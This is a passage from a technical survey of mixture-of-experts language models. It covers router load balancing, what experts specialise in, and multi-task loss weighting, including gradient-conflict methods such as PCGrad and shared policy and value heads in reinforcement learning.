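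Hou and Yurtsever use control theory to explain the difference in balance. A balancing loss pushes toward even routing only while there is an imbalance. Training settles where this push cancels the prediction loss's pull toward uneven routing, so some imbalance always remains and shrinks only as α grows. A bias accumulates past imbalances and can keep growing until the imbalance is gone. They therefore replaced the fixed step in the bias update with one proportional to the size of the imbalance. When the training data changed abruptly partway through, this version restored balance more tightly than either older method, at similar perplexity.

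A router can even work without being trained by a loss. Ahrac and colleagues built one in which each row is a running average of the tokens its expert has recently processed. A token goes to the experts whose averages it most resembles, with a bias added to balance the load. Perplexity on the training data was 15.40, against 15.01 for a learned router with a bias, and the gap was widest for rare tokens. The load was more even than with the learned router. Much of what a router learns from the prediction loss is thus a summary of what each expert has already processed, though they tested only one small model.

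Recent large models mostly use biases. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses Quantile Balancing, which calculates the biases directly and has no step size to tune. For each token, the method works out how much bias each expert would need to be chosen. It then sets each expert's bias so that it is enough for a fair share of tokens, which is one in 56 for Kimi K3. According to Neitemeier and colleagues, Kimi K3 estimates the required bias from a histogram of the whole batch, and the method needs no balancing loss.

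DeepSeek-V4 combines the step-by-step bias with a small balancing loss on each text sequence, meant to prevent extreme imbalance within it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same combination, with a fairly high coefficient of 0.0005 for the sequence loss to keep the load balanced on data unlike the pretraining data. The Beam model also has a penalty on very large router scores, with a coefficient of 0.00001. In both models, a weak balancing gradient still reaches the router and the layers below.

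The gradient persists because a single bias applies to the whole batch, while each group of processors handles only part of it. A batch can be balanced overall even if one part of it overloads some experts. Neitemeier and colleagues address this by adding a multiple of each expert's local overload directly to the gradient for its scores, so that one expert's overload does not alter another's correction. In a model with 7.5 billion parameters, the local overload of the busiest expert in the worst layer fell from 5.14 to 4.15 times an equal share, while the overload across the whole batch rose from 0.44 to 0.63. Average test accuracy rose from 48.25 to 48.56 percent, which could be chance, since they trained each version only once.

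### Grouping examples whose gradients agree

*Routing in Gradient Space* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss that directly measures whether the tokens that share an expert push its parameters in compatible directions, which neither the prediction loss nor a balancing loss does. The method takes the gradients that ordinary training computes for small groups of examples, and sums the matching entries across experts so that groups sent to different experts can be compared. For each expert, it adds up the gradients of that expert's groups, squares the length of the sum, and divides by the number of groups. The sum is longer when the gradients agree, because conflicting gradients cancel out.

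Suppose three gradients of length 1 are divided between two experts. The first two gradients have a similarity of 0.9, and the third has a similarity of 0.2 with each of them. Assigning the first two to the same expert gives a total reward of 2.9, while either of the other pairings gives 2.2. The added loss is the negative of this reward. Stop-gradients restrict it to the router, so the router trains on both the added loss and the task loss, while the experts and the shared layers train on the task loss alone.

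Li and colleagues tested this on mixtures of five to eight text-classification tasks, with a router that chose four of eight experts. When the whole model was trainable, accuracy was 1.07 percentage points higher than with the task loss alone. With frozen models and adapters as experts, it rose from 75.9 to 77.0 percent. In the adapter setup, two load-balancing losses made the load more even but gave 75.6 and 75.7 percent, slightly below the task loss alone. An earlier method, which penalises sending a token to an expert whose average gradient conflicts with the token's own, reached 74.4 percent.

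In a shorter experiment, the gain fell from 0.90 points at the best strength of the added loss to 0.49 points when the loss was ten times stronger. Each group contained examples from a single task, so the method needed task labels to sort the data. Pretraining text comes without such labels, and Li and colleagues tested the method only by fine-tuning existing models on English classification. It remains unclear whether the method would help train a large language model from scratch.

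### When the router's choices drift

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the model answers a question, a correct answer gets a reward of +1 and an incorrect one −1, and training makes the tokens of well-rewarded answers more likely. One loss still trains every part, but the model processes each answer once when writing it and again in training, and the router may choose different experts the second time. Jin and colleagues call this router drift.

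Drift can arise because the software that writes the answers uses lower numerical precision than the training software. It also arises because training updates the parameters after the model has written the answer. In the three-expert example, changing one score by just over 0.05 is enough to swap two experts. Tran Huu and colleagues prove that an input that drifts at random will almost surely eventually reach a boundary where the choice of experts changes, and that the first boundary it reaches almost surely involves a tie between just two experts.

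As a result, the reward for an answer can train experts that did not help write it and leave out experts that did. The token probabilities may not reveal this, because swapping two experts that produce the same output for a token leaves every probability unchanged but sends the gradient to different parameters.

One remedy is to record which experts were used to generate each answer and make the layer use them again in training. Jin and colleagues show that this biases the gradient. An expert that the current router would choose for a token, but that was not used to generate it, gets no gradient from that token, and neither does its router score. They propose instead to compare how much each expert was used for each answer during generation and during training, average the differences over the layers, and drop the 8 percent of answers that differ most. The model trains on the remaining answers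 with the router's current choices.

The tests used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, together with a standard correction for changes in token probabilities. When answer generation and training ran in parallel, so that many answers came from older versions of the model, filtering raised the average score on two sets of competition mathematics problems from 59.9 to 65.4 percent. Reusing the recorded experts gave 60.9 percent. On logic puzzles in the same setting, filtering scored 53.0 percent, slightly below both alternatives. It also did not help consistently when the model trained on each batch of answers in a single update, where drift should be lowest. All these figures are each run's best score during training, which favours runs with large fluctuations.

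The measure of drift is also coarse, because it compares only how often an answer used each expert in total. If two tokens exchange experts, the totals stay the same, so the answer can count as free of drift even though both tokens trained the wrong experts.

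## What experts trained on one loss come to specialise in

Researchers can find out how training has divided the work among the experts by running text through the finished model and recording which experts the router selects.

In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) tested whether experts had specialised in subjects such as mathematics or biology. Their open-weight model has eight experts per layer, of which the router picks two. They counted how often each expert processed tokens from different parts of the Pile, a public collection of text datasets. In the first, middle and last layers, the counts were very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. They differed slightly only for a set of artificially generated mathematics problems.

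The router's choices followed surface features of the text. It often sent the word "self" in Python code to the same expert, and it always sent indentation tokens in code to the same experts. In the middle layer, two consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert 24 to 28 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent by chance.

### Routing follows what the shared layers compute

Mixtral may be unusual in how little its experts specialised. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, suggest that this is because its developers probably started the experts as copies of one existing network. Several other models send text from different domains to noticeably different experts, and the paper explains why this happens and where it does not hold.

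Because the router is a single matrix, two tokens with nearly the same vectors get nearly the same scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove that the difference between two tokens' scores is at most the distance between the tokens along the main directions in which tokens vary, times a factor for how strongly the router responds to those directions, plus a usually small remainder.

A router gives similar tokens similar scores, but it can also give similar scores to very different tokens. Suppose each token is a pair of numbers and the router's two rows are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The tokens (3, 0) and (3.1, 0) get almost the same scores. But (3, 9) gets exactly the same scores as (3, 0), although it is far away, because the second number doesn't affect the scores. In five pretrained models tested on web text, similar tokens always got similar scores, and dissimilar tokens sometimes did too.

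An expert's specialisation depends on layers that it shares with every other expert. In the first layer of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to mostly the same experts in an everyday sentence and in code. In later layers, where attention had mixed in more of the surrounding text, it went to increasingly different ones. Text from a mathematics collection and text from the general web also have different representations, which explains the domain patterns that other researchers had seen.

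Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran solutions by 60 models to 30 competition mathematics problems through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they took the smallest set of experts that handled 80 percent of the routing in a layer. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of experts in both divided by the number in either, so two sets of 20 experts with 15 in common overlap by 60 percent. The overlap was about 60 percent both for solutions to the same problem by different models and for solutions to different problems by the same model. It was much higher for repeated attempts by one model at the same problem.

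So the model that wrote a solution affected the routing about as much as the problem did. This is evidence against the idea that an expert handles a particular kind of mathematical problem. The experiment doesn't show whether mathematics and law go to different experts, because every problem was mathematical.

Measuring expert use only on prompts can also be misleading. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts for an exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon, but the routing diverged as the model wrote its answer to the question. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers raised the prediction loss by less than 10 percent on prompts but substantially on generated answers.

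Experts with overlapping inputs are not necessarily interchangeable. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, compared the directions that experts' inputs occupy in six models, and found that two experts typically differ from each other about as much as tokens within one expert's region differ from each other. Yet the experts the router chose fitted their tokens better than other experts with a similar load. At the median, those other experts left 28 percent more of a token's representation unexplained. Adding lower-ranked chosen experts to the higher-ranked ones improved next-token prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive.

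### One domain or many unrelated topics

Text contains far more topics than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle many. *RouterInterp* examines whether an expert's topics are related, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, or unrelated.

The researchers identified the topics with sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that express a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable topic or pattern. For each expert, the researchers found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. A language model described each feature, and the researchers grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

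An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. They would all fall into one cluster if the expert covered one domain, and into about 16.6 if they were drawn at random. Experts are therefore more coherent than chance but far from covering a single domain. One expert responded to C and C++ preprocessor directives and also to spices and herbs.

*RouterInterp* offers two explanations for why experts mix topics. Topics that rarely appear together interfere little, so one expert can handle several of them. Load balancing over small batches also spreads the tokens of one document across many experts, which stops any expert from specialising in a whole domain.

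The cluster count treats all 20 features equally, so an expert that got nearly all its tokens from one domain could still score 11. But the researchers also repeated the Mixtral comparison on their models and found that experts received tokens from each part of the Pile roughly in proportion to its size.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) found clearer roles by having a language model describe each expert from the 20 passages where it contributed most, measured by the size of its weighted output. These roles were narrow. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another promotes words such as "inventor" in patents and legal documents.

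Researchers wrote new sentences to match the descriptions of 30 experts. For most sentences, the matching expert was among the eight in its layer that raised the probability of the expected word the most. In 80 percent of cases, the router did not choose these experts for sentences written to match other experts.

Both studies also scored how well their descriptions predict when an expert is active, using F1, which is 1 for perfect predictions. Most of Herbst and colleagues' descriptions scored above 0.8. When *RouterInterp* tested Herbst and colleagues' method on its own examples, that method averaged 0.31 for OLMoE and 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.60 and 0.49 for the *RouterInterp* method. The tests differ in difficulty. Always predicting "active" would score 0.67 on the first test, where half the examples were positive, and 0.26 on the second.

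The results are compatible if an expert has one obvious role and many smaller ones. The bracket-closing expert probably contributes most strongly at the end of a LaTeX expression, but most of the tokens the router sends it occur elsewhere.

### Experts that serve every domain

Some experts appear to be active in every domain. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, into nine domains and ranked the experts in three models by their average weight in each domain. The top experts were much the same across domains. In two of the models, which choose eight experts per token, pairs of domains shared on average between seven and eight of their top eight experts.

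Within these top groups, two to five experts per layer ranked high in almost every domain, forming a "standing committee". In the layers described in detail, the committee received between 30 and 70 percent of the total routing weight. Words such as "which" and "suppose" consistently went to committee experts, while chemical symbols and financial terms were spread across many others.

DeepSeek-V2-Lite, an older DeepSeek model, answered 39 percent of questions correctly when intact. Removing a committee from a single layer reduced this to 12 percent for an early layer, 9 percent for a middle layer and 3 percent for a late layer, and the model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions.

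By default, however, the researchers recorded routing only at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts tend to end similarly whatever the subject, so the committee may partly consist of experts for the ends of such prompts. This would also explain how a few experts can dominate in models trained with load balancing, since an expert can process an average share of all tokens and still dominate at one kind of token. Wang, Xu and colleagues also note that they did not systematically remove randomly chosen experts for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the damage was specific to the committee.

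### Domain patterns inside mixed experts

The evidence for domain specialisation is stronger inside experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied neurons, the intermediate numbers an expert computes between its input and output. Their nine groups of text covered chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese in two task formats each, plus code. A neuron's importance for a group depends on how active it is, how much weight the router gives its expert, and how strongly it affects the expert's output.

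In six models, the most important 6.25 percent of neurons in each layer were selected separately for each half of a group's documents. The two selections overlapped by 58 to 74 percent, compared with 15 to 24 percent for selections from different groups and about 6 percent expected for random selections. Part of the difference between groups comes from task format. Within the same subject, selections for multiple-choice and open-ended text overlapped by 35 percent on average, while the overlap within either format was more than 60 percent.

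These neurons are unevenly distributed over experts. For each group, 13 to 23 percent of experts held 66 to 83 percent of the neurons that were important for that group alone. These experts also received a larger share of the router's assignments on text from their own group than on other text, by 4 to 26 percentage points.

So some experts do prefer particular domains, but they also do other work. Other studies also find domain specialists. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) finds specialists for areas such as medicine and remote sensing in three models that process both images and text, but none of the models gives its top-ranked expert more than half the weight on average. *RouterInterp* cites findings that developers can remove half of a model's experts and keep most of its coding ability, and that some multilingual models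 have experts that prefer particular languages. It points out that these results show that an expert takes part in a task, not that it does nothing else.

Routing can also stay stable while an expert's internal work changes. Zhou and colleagues compared successive saved versions of OLMoE during pretraining. From one version to the next, the median correlation was 0.99 for the ranking of experts by importance and 0.94 for the ranking of neurons. Between the first and last versions, the correlation for neurons was only 0.34. Between many successive versions, neurons were reordered within experts even though less than 5 percent of the routing load had moved. A record of which tokens an expert receives therefore doesn't fully show what the expert has learned to do with them.

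### The number of documents that balancing covers

It is hard to judge how well a router divides tokens among experts, because nobody knows the right division. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, built a case where a reasonable division is known. They trained small models with a single layer of 32 experts on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts. The router chose four experts per token, so each language could have four experts of its own.

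One comparison model used a fixed rule that sent language-specific tokens to the four experts for their language. The rule applied to about half the tokens, and the router could send the rest, such as digits and punctuation, to any expert. This model had a lower prediction loss than every model with fully learned routing. Forcing all tokens to follow the language rule gave the worst result, so complete separation by domain did not minimise the common loss either.

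Specialisation here means the share of an expert's language-specific tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over the experts. It depended mainly on how many sequences the load balancing covered at once. Suppose a batch contains eight sequences in each language. Balancing within each sequence spreads the tokens of a German article evenly over all 32 experts, so every expert has to process German. Balancing over the whole batch lets four experts take all the German and still carry exactly a fair share each, because German makes up one eighth of the tokens and four experts are one eighth of the experts.

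Across 98 configurations, balancing over more sequences allowed experts to be both specialised and evenly used. Prediction loss was lower when specialisation and even use were both high. The choice among four balancing methods made little difference, and models 35 times larger behaved the same way. Languages in different scripts are much easier to separate than the topics in ordinary training text, so the experiment is better evidence of what balancing can prevent than of how experts in a large model would divide their work.

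### Pretraining experts to form usable groups

*EMO* changes the training procedure so that groups of experts specialise in domains without anyone labelling the domains. In a standard model, the router picks experts for each token separately, and many experts end up handling items such as prepositions or punctuation, which occur in every document. A user who wants only the model's medical ability therefore still needs most of the experts.

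*EMO* averages the router's probabilities over all the tokens in a document and selects the experts with the highest averages as that document's pool. The router can send each token only to experts in this pool. If a medical article's pool does not contain the expert that usually handles "of", the article's "of" tokens have to go to another expert. Over many documents, the experts in a pool learn to cover everything required to process documents of that kind.

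Each layer of the model has 128 experts. One always runs, and each token uses eight of the other 127. The pool size varies at random from 8 to 127 between documents, because a model trained with a fixed pool size worked poorly with any other. The loss is still the standard next-token prediction loss plus the usual balancing term. As in the language experiments, balancing over a few documents conflicted with the specialisation, so the developers balanced over many documents at once.

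*EMO* compares its model with a standard one trained on the same trillion tokens, after reducing both to the experts most relevant to each domain in tests such as MMLU. With a quarter of the experts, the *EMO* model lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy and the standard model more than 10. With an eighth of the experts, the losses were about 3 and 15 points. The complete models performed similarly on most tests, although the *EMO* model solved slightly fewer grade-school mathematics problems, 12.0 percent against 13.9.

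When the developers clustered tokens by how each model routed them, the standard model's clusters corresponded to categories such as prepositions and proper names. The *EMO* model's clusters corresponded to subjects such as health or US politics, and tokens from the same document mostly fell into the same cluster. Both models had the same architecture and data, so domain specialisation depends on how the developers restrict the router during training.

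In a preliminary test, the developers trained a group of 32 *EMO* experts further by itself, then put it back into the full model. The full model improved but did not perform as well as the group running alone, so a group can be partly independent after pretraining. During pretraining, however, its experts and the attention layers shared by all groups learned from one loss.

### What would show that an expert has its own objective

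These measurements cover which tokens an expert processes and what it contributes to the output. The routing could look the same whether developers trained an expert alone on German text or it came to specialise in German under the shared loss, so specialisation does not show that an expert has its own objective.

Evidence for a separate objective has to come from training. One check is to repeat a training step with the same input and routing weights but different outputs from the other chosen experts. An expert with a separate objective should get the same gradient both times. Experts in a standard language model would fail this check, as experts under the blended loss do.

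A claim that an expert has a learned goal would need evidence from behaviour. If the bracket-closing expert kept promoting closing brackets where they were wrong, that could be just a fixed response to certain inputs. It would be stronger evidence if the expert produced the same result another way when researchers blocked the usual one, even when doing so made the model's predictions worse. None of the studies above ran such a test.

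Even a positive result would be hard to attribute to one expert, because an expert keeps no state between tokens. Pursuing an outcome over several tokens would have to involve the attention layers and the other experts, so the evidence would point to a larger part of the network or to the whole model.

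## Separate losses on separate heads above shared layers

Experts in hidden layers share one loss because the training data contain no targets for them. Heads sit at the output, where targets often exist, so developers can give each head its own loss. Google's language model BERT (2018), for example, had one head that filled in missing words and another that judged whether one sentence followed another. *AHA* (2025) cites BERT to illustrate the usual way of training such a network, which is to minimise a fixed weighted sum of the losses:

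L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂

As in the small two-output network, each head has a separate objective because only its own loss reaches it. Both losses reach the shared layers below, so the gradient there is *w₁g₁* + *w₂g₂*, where *g₁* and *g₂* are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the shared parameters. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) points out that the shared layers make up most of the network in the usual design. Most parameters therefore train on the weighted sum of the two losses.

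The loss weights affect heads and shared layers differently. Tripling *w₁* makes plain gradient descent change head 1 three times as fast, but the best setting of that head for given shared layers stays the same. In the shared layers, tripling *w₁* changes the compromise that training reaches between the losses.

### One shared value with two targets

Suppose the shared layers produce a single adjustable value *s*, and two tasks use it directly as their answer. The target is 1 for task A and −1 for task B, so the losses are ½(*s* − 1)² and ½(*s* + 1)², and their gradients are *s* − 1 and *s* + 1. With equal weights, the gradients add up to 2*s*, and training stops at *s* = 0. With weights of 3 and 1, their weighted sum is 4*s* − 2, and training stops at *s* = 0.5.

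| Arrangement | Value of *s* | Loss for task A | Loss for task B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weights 3:1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| Task A only | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| One head per task | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the weights only trades one loss against the other. Every value of *s* from −1 to 1 lies on the Pareto front, the set of settings at which no loss can fall without another rising.

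The last row adds two heads, which multiply *s* by *a* for task A and by *b* for task B. With *s* = 1, *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, both answers are exactly right. Training can find this solution. Starting from *s* = 0.5 and *a* = *b* = 1, it raises *a* and lowers *b*, while *s* at first falls because task B has the larger error. Once *b* is negative, both losses push *s* up, so they no longer conflict. But if *s* started at 0 with *a* = *b*, every gradient would be zero and the parameters would never change. Developers avoid this by starting the parameters at different random values.

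### When heads can absorb a conflict

A head can rescale, flip or recombine the shared layers' output, but it can't recover information that those layers have dropped. Suppose each input contains two independent numbers *p* and *q*, each of them 1 or −1, and task A must output *p* and task B must output *q*. If the shared layers output a single number and the heads can only multiply it, the tasks cannot both succeed. Task B has an average loss of 0.5 if that number is *p*, and each task has an average loss of 0.25 if it is *p* + *q*.

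Adding capacity either below or above the split solves the problem. Both losses can reach zero if the shared layers pass two numbers to the heads. They can also reach zero with the single number 2*p* + *q*, if the heads have enough layers to compute *p* and *q* from its four possible values.

Separating losses by head doesn't help when two tasks use the same head. A language model uses one next-token head for almost everything, even when developers reward different outputs separately, so the input has to show which task applies. If one dataset answers a prompt with "yes" and another of equal size answers it with "no", the model can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.5.

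Real networks often have enough capacity to fit all their tasks. Kurin and colleagues trained a network to recognise 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities. Without measures against overfitting, the plain sum of losses and most specialised methods quickly brought every task's training loss close to its minimum. The network was limited by how well it did on new photographs. Capacity mattered more in translation. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained networks to translate English into both French and Chinese, and larger networks improved the whole range of trade-offs between the two languages.

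### A router for each task

Developers can also let the tasks diverge below the heads. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Task Relationships in Multi-task Learning with Multi-gate Mixture-of-Experts*, considered recommendation systems that predict, for example, both which films people will buy and whether they will like them afterwards. They found that the accuracy of common multi-task networks depended heavily on how the tasks were related. Their design puts shared experts below the heads and gives each task its own router, which weights the experts' outputs for that task's head.

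In the example with targets 1 and −1, suppose two experts output adjustable values *e₁* and *e₂*. Task A's router weights them 0.9 and 0.1, and task B's router weights them 0.1 and 0.9. Both losses reach zero at *e₁* = 1.25 and *e₂* = −1.25. If both routers weighted the experts equally, the two tasks would get the same output and their losses would conflict again.

Each router trains on only one task's loss, so the routers, like the heads, have separate objectives, but the experts train on both losses. If both experts start at 0, the gradient for *e₁* is −0.9 from task A and +0.1 from task B, so task B cancels a ninth of task A's effect. An expert gets a separate objective only if the other task's router gives it a weight of zero. Ma and colleagues tested the design on artificial data in which they controlled how related the tasks were, and on a recommendation system with hundreds of millions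 of users. They report that the design let the network represent more and train more easily.

Separating parameters also prevents tasks from learning from each other's data. Huang and Lim (2026), in *Functional Cross-layer Experts Routing for One-step Diffusion Distillation*, derive a condition for when separation helps. The interference it removes must exceed the helpful transfer it loses, plus a penalty for each part training on less data and a margin for error. They therefore split the feed-forward networks of an image generator into one part that always runs and seven that a router chooses from. With four of the seven active, the generator scored 0.822 on a test of how well images match their descriptions, versus 0.787 for an undivided network. A version with three routed parts, with one active, scored only 0.742. The versions differ in how much of the network runs, so the comparison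 doesn't isolate the effect of separation.

### Removing the conflicting component of a gradient

A different remedy leaves the network as it is and alters the gradients. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, define two gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative:

cos = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|)

The cosine of the angle between two tasks' gradients, *g₁* and *g₂*, is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A small gradient descent step on one task's loss, with learning rate η, changes the other task's loss by about −η(*g₁* · *g₂*), so the other loss rises when the cosine is negative.

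Yu and colleagues expect conflicting gradients to cause trouble when one is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. A step then improves the task with the larger gradient less, and harms the other task more, than the gradients predict. They do not consider conflict alone harmful, since following the sum of the gradients still lowers the sum of the losses.

Their method, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the component that opposes the other. If *g₁* and *g₂* conflict, it replaces *g₁* with:

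g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

PCGrad treats *g₂* the same way, using the original *g₁*, and then adds the results. If two shared parameters have the gradients *g₁* = (1, 0) and *g₂* = (−2, 2), with a cosine of −0.71, it turns them into (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 2). The table shows the approximate effect of one step of size 0.01.

| Method | Combined gradient | Change in loss 1 | Change in loss 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
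| Plain sum | (−1, 2) | +0.01 | −0.06 |
| PCGrad | (0.5, 2.5) | −0.005 | −0.04 |

PCGrad lets both losses fall but slows progress on loss 2. Its step, (0.5, 2.5), equals 3*g₁* + 1.25*g₂*, so a weighted sum with weights of 3 and 1.25 would have produced the same step. Kurin and colleagues prove that, in general, PCGrad is equivalent to choosing new task weights at every step. With more than two tasks, the choice is partly random.

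In the example with one shared value and no heads, PCGrad doesn't move *s* if it is between −1 and 1. The two gradients have opposite signs there, so their cosine is −1 and removing the conflicting components leaves zero. If *s* starts at 0.9, it stays there, with losses of 0.005 and 1.805. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can stop at such points, but they expect this to be rare in practice because gradients from small batches of data are noisy and almost never exactly opposite.

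### Comparing the remedies with a tuned weighted sum

Yu and colleagues reported large gains, including more than 30 percentage points on a set of simulated robot tasks. Two studies from 2022 found that such gains largely disappear when the ordinary weighted sum of losses is tuned as carefully.

Xin and colleagues trained models to translate English into French and Chinese, and weighted the two tasks by varying the share of French examples from 10 to 90 percent. PCGrad and several similar methods all ended on the trade-off curve traced by these simple runs. The methods' implied task weights barely changed during most runs, so they behaved like fixed weights. In a version with French and a far smaller Romanian dataset, sampling Romanian about 30 percent of the time and French the rest gave the best results on new text for both languages. The specialised methods ended up near equal weights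 and did significantly worse.

The study also suggests why earlier comparisons favoured the new methods. Trying only three widely spaced learning rates made results vary six to seven times as much as changing the random seed, so a new method can seem better because the method it was compared with had a poorly chosen learning rate. Computing a separate gradient for each task also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. A network with four times as many layers, trained on a plain weighted sum of the losses, ran at about the same speed and did better on both languages.

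Kurin and colleagues used the plain sum of the losses, without tuning the weights, and added standard measures against overfitting, such as stopping training early. No specialised method consistently beat this approach on image tasks or simulated robot tasks. On the 40 attributes, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum. With 50 robot tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad.

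They suggest that the specialised methods help mainly by reducing overfitting. One of them, GradDrop, randomly deletes gradient entries according to how the signs of the tasks' gradients disagree. A version that ignored the signs gave nearly the same results, which is hard to explain if GradDrop works by resolving conflicts.

According to *AutoScale* (2025), a weighted sum of losses cannot reach every point on the Pareto front when the front is not convex, and finding good weights usually takes several training runs. The paper proposes estimating the weights within a single run. It also acknowledges that weighted sums match or beat the alternatives in large experiments.

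### Conflicts between languages and skills in a language model

Recent work on language models applies the same ideas to losses that share one head but use different data. In *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on eight languages, treating each language as a task. The cosines between the languages' gradients were often negative in Llama-3-8B. They were mostly positive in Qwen3-8B, which already handled many of the languages well, though sharp conflicts occasionally occurred. The conflicts were concentrated in certain layers, often early or late ones.

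PCGrad and two related methods beat ordinary fine-tuning on evenly mixed languages by 0.8 to 1.8 points on average for the eight languages, and by 0.9 to 2.7 points for five languages outside the training data. Applying the methods layer by layer or to the whole model made little difference, so the location of the conflicts seems to matter little. Hoang and colleagues did not compare the methods with a range of tuned language weights, the baseline that matched them in Xin and colleagues' experiments, so the gains may not hold against that baseline.

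Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic and programming. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given answers, raised scores in the trained subject by 4.0 points on average but lowered scores in the others by 5.1. Reinforcement learning raised scores in the trained subject by 6.8 points and in the others by 2.3.

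The effect was strongest when training covered one subject after another. With supervised fine-tuning, this lowered accuracy on logic puzzles from 31 to 9 percent. When the subjects were mixed, which amounts to a plain weighted sum of their losses, accuracy was 34 percent. Much of the harm thus came from training on the subjects one at a time.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to how it scores answers. It compares several answers to the same question with their average, so the scores add up to zero, and any gradient component that all the answers share cancels out. Supervised fine-tuning has no such cancellation. Under reinforcement learning, the parameter changes for different subjects had cosines of about 0.00001 with one another, compared with 0.1 to 1 in magnitude under supervised fine-tuning. Yet reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised science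 accuracy from 34.9 to 42.5 percent, so the angle between two tasks' parameter changes does not fully predict how training on one affects the other. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning also reduces conflicts when developers merge separately trained models.

The amount of gradient conflict varies between systems. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) reports that the gradients for writing a report and for extra clinical tasks conflicted 53.8 percent of the time, and uses this to argue against fixed weights. That figure alone is weak evidence, because unrelated gradients would conflict about half the time by chance. *TRINITY* (2026), a benchmark paper on finding highlights in videos, reports the cosines between the gradients of three losses in a model trained for this task. The cosines were negative early in training and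 then settled near zero. A conflict-removing method left that pattern almost unchanged.

Some developers now control the weighted sum more carefully without changing the gradients' directions. In *WePM* (2026), a training method for models that handle several kinds of media, a task's influence is the product of its weight, the number of batches it gets and its average gradient. The developers set the weight and the number of batches explicitly so that a task does not dominate just because its dataset is large or its loss has a large scale.

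### Policy and value heads

Reinforcement learning often puts two heads on one network. The policy head gives a probability for each possible action, and the value head predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the value head predicted. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the value loss dominates, the shared layers may become good at predicting reward but poor at improving actions. If the policy loss dominates, the reward predictions may become inaccurate and destabilise training.

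In *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020), Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues reduced this interference by training in two alternating phases. The policy phase trains a policy network on the policy loss and a separate value network on the value loss. After 32 rounds, an auxiliary phase trains an extra value head attached to the policy network, along with the layers beneath it. A penalty keeps the policy's action probabilities close to what they were when the auxiliary phase began. The shared layers thus learn features useful for predicting reward without much change in behaviour.

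On 16 computer games, the method learned from less experience than a carefully tuned standard algorithm in nearly every game. Three further experiments help explain why:

- Simply using two separate networks performed worse on these games, so the policy did benefit from features that the value loss had trained.
- Running the auxiliary phase too often hurt performance, which suggests that some interference remained.
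- The policy did best with one pass over each batch of experience, while training on the value targets benefited from about six. A single combined loss forces both to reuse the data equally.

A version with one network worked almost as well. During the policy phase, a stop-gradient at the last shared layer kept the value loss out of the shared layers, so only the policy loss changed them. During the auxiliary phase, the developers removed the stop-gradient and the shared layers trained on the value loss plus the penalty.

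Interference between gradients may not be the whole explanation. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) argue that the two heads need different information, so one set of shared layers generally cannot be ideal for both. Their example is an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. It can act well knowing only whether the current part is defective, but to predict its future reward it also needs to know how many parts are left.

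When the two heads had separate networks trained on the same kind of games, the policy's network held 20 percent less information about which training level the agent was in than a shared network did, and the value network held 35 percent more. Identifying the level can help predict reward in that level, but it also lets a policy memorise levels instead of learning skills that carry over to new ones.

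Current systems separate the value function from the policy to different degrees. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a language model's value head often shares the model's main layers with the policy. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) and *ADAPT* (2026) both put a stop-gradient below the value head, the first in language-model agents and the second in a navigation system. *Learning While Deploying* (2026), which trains a fleet of robots, uses fully separate networks for the policy and value function.

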